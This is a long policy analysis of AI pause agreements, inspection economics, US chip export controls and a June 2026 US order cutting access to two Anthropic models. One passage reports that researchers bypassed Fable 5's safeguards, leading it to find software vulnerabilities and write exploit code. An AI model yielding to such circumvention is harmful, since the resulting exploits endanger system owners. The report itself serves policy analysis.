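| Leader advances | 3.2 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

The model assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 =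 0.6.

Without inspections, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back.

Inspections change the calculation. Let m be the monthly rate at which inspectors discover a breakout, and w the response window in months. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes development, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheat ends up with 1.0. If nobody finds out in time, the cheat gets 3.2. Compliance pays at least as well as cheating when

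2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw),

which rearranges to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs proportionally more monitoring.

Each country will accept monitoring only if the burden is no greater than its gain from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the burden at 27m for each country, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. Deterrence and consent are both possible only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

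At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and m needs to be only 0.0319, which gives a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would still succeed about half the time. These odds would do little to reassure critics such as Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to cheat.

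### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause neither side's best model improves, so the visible gap stays the same, but compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that breaks out of the pause after a year has as far to go as it had on the first day, but its research is twice as fast.

Under the simple formula, doubling the follower's own research in the earlier example reduces u from 4 to 2 and the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling it again reduces the time to 5.2 months. The full model gives slightly longer times.

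| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the required 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement stops working. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but inspections would cost so much that both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China agreement, includes a five-year pause.

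In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that froze chip stocks as well as training would keep the window from closing in this way. The freeze would need its own inspections, but a ban on training alone would let the parties keep accumulating the chips they could use to break it.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on compute growth, restart time and monitoring costs. It would last only until month 10.9 if either compute doubled every three months instead of six or the leader needed two months to restart its programme. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither side would sign. If it cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, when a breakout could no longer succeed before the planned 36-month pause ended.

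An agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and have inspectors verify this. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Cooperation would become more valuable relative to cheating, which would extend the baseline agreement to month 25.5.

### Rivals that are more alike

In Gan's model, equal rivals have more difficulty reaching a stable bargain than unequal ones, because neither has much time to respond. In the table, the follower remains six months behind but has more compute of its own and less diffusion.

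| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Own research relative to leader's | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 per cent | 0.13 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61 per cent | 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 per cent | 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never |

A follower with equal compute needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the one in the first row. Cheaper inspections could still make an agreement workable, since halving their cost reduces the required window to 3.45 months.

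The follower in the first row looks weaker than China. Its own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates a 16-to-1 American advantage, which would give Chinese labs about 6 per cent of the leader's compute. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, their own research would then be a quarter as fast as the leader's, which is close to the second row. If Chinese labs use their chips as well as American labs do, the agreement would last roughly eight to ten months, about half the headline figure.

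When the two countries have equal capability as well as equal compute, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether an agreement can work then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement works if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but one can last until month 12.4 if it takes twelve months. Rivals who think a small lead would be decisive therefore have the least chance of a deal.

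Lieshout reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, arguing that disparities in capability make states less sensitive to unequal gains. Both arguments suggest that a limit may be easier to agree on while one side is clearly ahead, although the weaker side then has more reason to object that the limit keeps it behind.

Unequal stakes also affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expects 55 per cent of strategic control instead of half, both under the agreement and in a race, the agreement ends at month 10.8, because the follower gains less from cooperating and more from an unanswered breakout. At 60 per cent it ends at month 2.9. If the follower expects 55 per cent instead, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

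A small offset can partly undo the damage. Gan does not model offsets, but the same formulas can include one. If the leader with the 55 per cent share paid the follower 0.06 for complying, the required window would fall from 8.9 months to about 7.9, and the agreement would last until about month 15. The payment is small compared with the follower's cooperative payoff of 2.3, but it works because the follower is closer to cheating and less willing to pay for inspections.

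The baseline also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window instead shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the follower runs out of time first and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

### Rules that only the leader follows

Gan also simulates what happens when the leader restrains itself while the follower races. Several of the rules resemble the AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country, first assuming that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the top of the capability scale, then assuming that both countries continue until they reach it.

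| The leader's policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both continue to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Only older models for AI research | 87 per cent | 97 per cent |
| A quarter of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 5 per cent of compute for capability, 25 per cent for safety | 41 per cent | 86 per cent |
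| Pause of 12 months with safety research | 29 per cent | 94 per cent |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it slows the leader most towards the end, when models are powerful and each month is dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, with equally powerful models but less safety research. Its contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. The rule about older models fails for the same reason. Limiting capability work to a fixed low share of compute spreads the delay over the whole period and does much better.

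The right-hand column weakens the case against the ceiling. If the follower still poses a danger after the leader arrives, the ceiling is no worse than a race, and almost no policy the leader adopts alone makes the world safe. The claim that a one-sided ceiling backfires holds only if the winner can protect everyone, perhaps by stopping the other country's programme.

On the more hopeful assumption, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, barely less than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. The follower's participation matters because it allows a longer pause. A leader pausing alone would lose first place after 12 months, whereas a mutual pause could last 24 months and lower the risk to 7 per cent. If both countries then continued to the top, however, the risk would be 79 per cent.

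### How much depends on assumptions

Gan describes the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate of national capabilities or catastrophe risk. The 75 per cent risk at full speed and the 18 months the leader takes to go from 0 to 1 are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The growth of compute, the returns to research, the cost of monitoring and the leader's patience are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The main finding, that growing compute shortens the response window, is much more secure than the specific figure of month 18.9.

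An especially important inconsistency is that the game assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, while the simulated race carries 80 per cent. If governments believed the simulation, the leader would at first rather let a cheat go ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to resume development would not be credible, and no amount of inspection would deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would end almost as soon as it began.

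In the baseline, a breakout also counts as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen models, but passing them does not necessarily win the race. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. The leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches the top first, at month 39.6. The follower benefits from breaking out only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it militarily before the leader recovered.

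If arriving first were all that mattered, the follower would have no reason to break out, and the leader would be the side that needed monitoring. Under the same payoffs, an agreement that had to deter only the leader from racing to the top would last until month 22.8. China would then need the inspections more than the United States would, the reverse of how American critics usually describe the problem.

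Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the risk that inspections expose a country's weaknesses. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider that risk the reason arms control is rare.

### What rivals know about each other

Gan assumes that both countries know the size of the gap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which they may not. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each decides how careful to be. Each unit of care a state takes lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's level of care and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

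The danger depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Both states are careful if luck dominates, because cutting corners then gains little, but each has a strong reason to cut corners if the slightly better performer almost always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small advantages to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published freely. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and they accepted more risk to get it.

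Knowing the rival's capability can reduce the danger if the gap is wide, because states then compete less, or increase it if the gap is narrow, because they cut corners to win. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of care equals the gap divided by enmity. Enmity is how bad it is to lose to this rival, on a scale from 0 to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.45 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a leader with a gap of 0.09 accepts a 90 per cent chance.

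Openness is safer than secrecy on average across all possible gaps, unless the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, a figure with no obvious equivalent in real research. Risk also rises if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then benefits less from its own care. This gives a leader another reason to doubt what it can achieve alone.

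Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missiles without proving that he had them, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. The authors think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Their example of harmful openness is Sputnik, whose launch in October 1957 revealed that the two countries were close in space technology and set off the space race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the theory because there is only one chosen example for each combination of gap and secrecy.

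Inspections under an AI agreement would therefore carry a risk that Gan does not count. Each side would learn from declared chips and audited training runs how close the other was. That knowledge would help to deter cheating while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement collapsed when the two sides were nearly equal, both would enter a decisive race knowing exactly how little separated them. If the gap were wide, the same knowledge would calm both sides.

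The size of the gap also affects whether the leader can secure restraint by offering something in return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A more capable and hostile rival may need an inducement to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by leaving. But when the rewards for being first are high, it prevents a race only at some gap sizes.

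## What chip export limits have done to the balance of compute

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the advanced computing hardware that other countries can buy. These export controls work like a compute cap, except that the country imposing them does not limit its own compute. In the earlier example, country A would cap country B's compute and keep buying hardware itself.

The controls are therefore weak evidence of whether rivals would keep a cap they had negotiated. China never agreed to the controls, gains nothing by obeying them and can lawfully escape them by making its own chips. A negotiated cap would cover Chinese-made chips too. It would also make American companies give up some growth and admit inspectors, which no export rule has required. The controls are better evidence about practical problems, such as how to count chips that a company uses in another country,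 and about how partner states respond when their bloc's leader imposes a cap on them.

### From a limit on China to caps on most of the world

*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) traces the system to October 7, 2022, when the bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, issued new controls on advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment, and exports for use in supercomputers and chip factories. More rules followed in October 2023. The bureau says they are meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them. A country that cannot import chips has a strong reason to make its own, and limits on equipment make that harder.

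The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) revised both sets of limits again. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies.

American law applies to these foreign factories through a foreign direct product rule. Under the version in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an advanced chip made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The rule lets the US government limit sales of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

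On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip export limits from China and a few other countries to most of the world. Its main allowances appear in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

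| Buyer | Limit, in chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 |
|---|---|
| The 18 closest partners | None |
| Most other countries | 50,000 per country |
| The same countries, after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 per country |
| An approved company based in one of them | 320,000 over two years |
| An approved American or closely allied company building in one of them | 7 per cent of its global AI compute |
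| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licences normally refused |

Each country's cap was 790 million in total processing performance, a score for computing power, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. CSIS converts this into 49,901 H100s. The cap covered the whole period up to the end of 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

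A fixed total like this becomes more restrictive as technology improves, because the same amount of computing becomes a smaller share of what the leading countries have. CSIS calculates that the same allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 of its GB300s. The 7 per cent allowance would not have become outdated in this way, because it grew with the company. Negotiators writing a cap would also have to choose between a fixed total and a share, and the side that expects the other to grow quickly has good reason to ask for a share.

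CSIS describes the aim as keeping the capped countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the framework set at training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The chip caps could not have achieved this alone, because 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months if each sustained about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during a large training run. The framework therefore limited training as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security required approved companies to get permission before training a closed model above the threshold anywhere outside the closest partner countries. They could fine-tune such a model outside those countries, but with no more than 25 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

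One part of the framework did restrict the American side. An American company with the most trusted status had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and its closest partners combined. These rules limited where companies could build but not how much. They would have changed little for the industry as a whole because, as CSIS points out, more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States. Some companies had more at stake, such as Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS thought this would exceed the 7 per cent limit.

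### How partner states reacted to the country caps

The framework gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of its provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The country caps therefore did not change anyone's stock of chips, and the evidence about them consists of complaints and forecasts.

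CSIS expected bitterness from governments that considered themselves close to Washington. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the framework put them in the same group as Yemen. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were also in that group. CSIS predicted that such countries would first try to get into the top group. If that failed, they might move towards China, or work together to build a modest AI industry that depended on neither power. They would also have had a reason to favour open-weight models, which the framework did not restrict and which Chinese labs publish in large numbers.

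Malaysia stood to lose most. CSIS cites projections that its data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's AI chips. At roughly a thousand H100s per megawatt, that share could power well over a million chips, but the country cap would have been 50,000. Chips owned by approved companies would have been exempt from the cap, and this exemption would have helped American cloud firms in Malaysia much more than local ones.

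Whether the cap of 50,000 chips helped or hurt a country depended on what that country could have bought without it. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, so CSIS expected them to benefit from an allowance. It also thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clarity.

Oracle argued in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the framework would probably push the rest of the world to Chinese technology. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, and its prediction depended on China having chips to sell. CSIS judged that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could not replace Nvidia in the short term. The risk that partners would change sides was therefore smaller in 2025 than it would be once Chinese factories could supply them.

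A negotiated cap on whole blocs would create a similar problem. Washington would have to divide its bloc's allowance among governments that each had a case for special treatment, and the protests of 2025 suggest it would struggle to do so even before reaching an agreement with Beijing.

### The H200 rule as a ratio limit

The Trump administration relaxed the limits for China. On December 8, 2025, it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip and that the United States would receive 25 per cent, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The payment is a kind of compensation to the United States for giving up some of its relative advantage.

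The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau handles applications to sell the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips to users in China and Macau. The bureau had normally refused these licences, but from January 15, 2026, it would consider each application individually.

For each chip model, an exporter must show that the total computing power it ships to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and military users remain barred.

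A limit of one half sounds restrictive, but its effect depends on how far ahead the United States already is. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, close to the lower estimates of the current gap. The ratio stays the same only if China gets one new unit for every ten that the United States gets. At one for every two, China's stock grows five times as fast in percentage terms. If the United States buys F more units and China takes its full allowance, the ratio becomes

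(100 + F)/(10 + F/2),

which falls towards 2 as F grows. By the time the United States has doubled its stock to 200, China has 60 and the ratio is 3.3 to 1. Using the Institute for Progress's relation between compute and capability, the American lead from compute would shrink from just under 11 months to less than six.

The actual rule is tighter because it covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000. American purchases of more powerful chips, such as the B200, add nothing to China's allowance. The next table shows what happens when the United States buys 100 more units and only some of them are H200s. It excludes earlier American purchases and any chips China makes, rents or smuggles.

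| H200s as a share of new American purchases | China's largest permitted purchase | Stocks afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 50 | 200 and 60 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 40 per cent | 20 | 200 and 30 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 200 and 20 | 10 to 1 |
| 5 per cent | 2.5 | 200 and 12.5 | 16 to 1 |

The rule narrows the gap only if H200s make up more than a fifth of what the United States buys. If the United States starts with a 16-fold lead, that threshold falls to an eighth.

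The rule counts purchases from the date the chip first went on sale, so earlier American purchases increase China's allowance. If 20 of the original 100 American units were H200s, China could import 10 units immediately. That would double its stock and cut the ratio to 5 to 1 before the United States bought anything more. China's allowance would then grow slowly, or stop growing, as American buyers moved on to newer chips, so the rule would work more like a single large transfer than a lasting ratio.

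The bureau says it wants to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal would still be met if the United States lost most of a tenfold lead.

China does not appear to have wanted the chips, at least at first. Two days before the rule took effect, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. A refusal would make sense if Beijing cared more about giving its own chipmakers a market than about quickly increasing compute. The licences also require buyers to describe their security arrangements and list the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely, and Washington can stop approving sales at any time.

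Sacks's remark is weak evidence of how many chips China eventually bought. He was describing the mood before the first licences under the new rule, and Beijing may have been bargaining for better terms. But the episode shows why negotiators should not assume that each side will fill its share under a ratio limit. A ratio only caps what the weaker side may hold, and a government may leave part of its allowance unused to avoid depending on its rival.

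### Rented chips and the limits of November 2026

Chinese companies could also turn down the H200 because they could rent American chips abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that selling access to computing power was not an export, since the provider sent nothing to the user. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If AI chips used half of that power, ByteDance would have about 300,000 H100s there, six times as many as the Diffusion Framework allowed for all of Malaysia.

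The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will give a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. The rule therefore counts compute by the nationality of the user's parent company, not by where the chips are. Under a negotiated ceiling, the same method would count ByteDance's Norwegian cluster towards China's total.

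Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed above for training, 750 chips would need about five months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, and more than 50 years to match its estimate for Grok 4. Chinese companies can thus still rent enough for small projects without a licence, but not enough for frontier training unless they can spread one run over data centres that the bureau does not treat as linked.

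A group of 750 chips uses less than one megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably, so the bureau relies on exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. They also have to distinguish between kinds of work, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could use large numbers of chips for such systems, and someone would have to check that it was not using them to train a language model.

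The rule also affects American partners. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, except those going to American-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates needs them too, except for sales among approved parties, and that Israeli chip designers without prior approval face immediate disruption. Singapore, Israel and the Emirates are members of Pax Silica, so belonging to the American bloc does not exempt a country from these limits.

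Washington has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip rules against countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such disclosure would be useful for a negotiated cap, whichever bloc the chips served.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau will judge each application separately.

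The effect could be large because Chinese companies rent so many of their chips. If the rule halved the leading Chinese labs' compute, the ratio would rise from 16:1 to 32:1 and the American lead from compute would grow by 3.25 months. But little will change if the bureau approves most applications.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even without export controls, because they spend far more. In the plans that Brookings compared, the four American companies would spend an average of about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chinese companies have also weakened the controls by renting and smuggling American chips. The Institute for Progress's formula gives a rough estimate of how much each of these factors matters.

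| Basis of comparison | United States to China | Lead from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending alone | 9 to 1 | 10.3 months |
| Compute that the top labs can actually use | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| The same, if China had no American chips | 48 to 1 | 18.2 months |

The last row leaves out the two-thirds of Chinese compute that 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply by the end of 2027. This triples the ratio, bringing it close to the 50-to-1 gap in chip production, as one would expect if China had to rely on its own factories.

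By this reckoning, the controls as enforced account for a little under three months of the 13-month lead, and controls without any leaks would add about five more. The three-month figure is probably too low. Chinese companies may plan to spend less because they cannot buy the chips they want, in which case the ninefold gap in spending is partly a result of the controls. American spending plans also include much that is not AI hardware. And the table mixes figures for individual companies, labs and countries, so it cannot give an answer accurate to within a month or two.

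The effect on models is harder to see. Distillation makes up for part of the compute shortage, so much of the controls' effect doesn't show up in model rankings. There is also no useful comparison with earlier years, because Epoch's average lag covers only models released since 2023, when the controls were already in force.

Signs of a chip shortage are clearest when Chinese companies run models for users, as with Moonshot's slow Kimi K2 service. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that China still faced bottlenecks in deploying AI and running it at scale. Distillation can make a model better or cheaper to train, but it does not supply the chips needed to serve millions of users. More money would help only if Chinese companies could spend it on chips.

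### Did the controls preserve the lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies that need the best chips rent American ones in foreign data centres or obtain them illegally, despite the extra cost and the risk of losing access. This suggests that Chinese substitutes are not good enough or too scarce. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing technology. The limits on chipmaking equipment help to keep Huawei behind.

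Even leaky controls may have been useful to the United States, because they moved a large part of Chinese compute to countries where it has influence and could later try to cut off access. It began trying in November 2026. If Chinese companies had bought the same chips and installed them in China, the United States would have had no comparable way to cut off access to them.

The best counterargument is that the controls have created a market for Chinese chips. Huawei would otherwise have had to win customers from Nvidia, but it now sells to companies that cannot count on Nvidia, and their orders pay for better chips and more factories. Frequent changes in American policy strengthen this effect. Washington tightened its rules repeatedly from 2022 to January 2025, eased them in May 2025, made H200 exports possible in January 2026 and tightened the rules again in November. A Chinese company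 planning data centres for the next five years would be unwise to depend on American chips even when it could buy them. If Sacks was right that China rejected the H200, relaxing a limit may not restore the lost demand for American chips.

The same refusal can support the opposite conclusion. If Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway, selling China more American chips would not have slowed its switch to domestic ones, and would only have given Chinese labs more compute in the meantime. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how fast Chinese chip output would have grown without controls. That can't be inferred from the 50-to-1 gap in production, because a small industry can still be growing very quickly.

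For the next few years, the evidence favours supporters of export controls. China still gets most of its AI compute from American chips, so losing them would hurt immediately, while replacing them will bring benefits only when Chinese factories can make advanced chips in large numbers. But the controls become less useful as China replaces American chips with its own. Washington can restrict TSMC's chips because TSMC relies on American technology. It could not limit chips that China made with its own designs and equipment unless Beijing agreed to count them.

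## What regional limits on AI access and use have done

Regional limits on AI deployment have a shorter record than chip export controls. The clearest case so far is a US order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from using two AI models and ended up cutting off Americans' access as well.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

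Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that earlier American controls had focused on chips and the tools for making them.

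The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to identify their users. Until suppliers have such controls, a limit by nationality is likely to also shut out citizens of the country that imposes it.

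On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so users still faced some disruption after the order ended.

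The American side bore most of the losses. Customers lost access to the two models for about eighteen days but kept Anthropic's others, including Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a press article reposted on the Link mailing list, reported that the order was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, and that growth has since recovered. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). He also pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

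What China lost is less clear. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them all and produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, and its test covered only that report. But if the result is right, China already had this ability and the order did not keep it from them.

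### Did the order push users towards Chinese models?

AI Central argues that the suspension had a lasting effect on the market because it gave American companies an immediate reason to try Chinese models. AI Central's *The Undercut* adds that US firms' use of Chinese models surged during the eighteen days Fable 5 was offline, but gives no figure for the increase.

The evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, processed through OpenRouter. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of usage in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 per cent in 2025, according to ARY News' report on the study, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

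Growth was faster still in early 2026. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese labs' share rose from 15 to 52 per cent in the year to mid-April. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), using the same platform's data, found that Chinese models took a lasting lead around March 19, twelve weeks before the order. It attributes the lead partly to a series of new, aggressively priced Chinese models.

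Figures for American companies alone show the same timing, though they differ in size. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models accounted for more than 30 per cent of these companies' tokens in every week from February 8 and peaked at 46 per cent, after averaging 11 per cent over the previous twelve months. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports a record of about 58 per cent, with a brief rise to 63 per cent in the first week of July. It also reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in March.

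An earlier start does not rule out an extra push in June. The weekly shares in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), compiled by a personal website from OpenRouter's data, allow a closer test. The combined rows below are sums of those shares.

| Share of tokens, per cent | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
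| Zhipu AI (GLM models) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

Zhipu's GLM seems to have taken most of its new business from other Chinese companies, although *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it took the share Anthropic lost. The five Chinese companies together had about the same share before and after the order. Between the second week and the fourth, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost a combined 9.3 points, while Anthropic lost 3.1.

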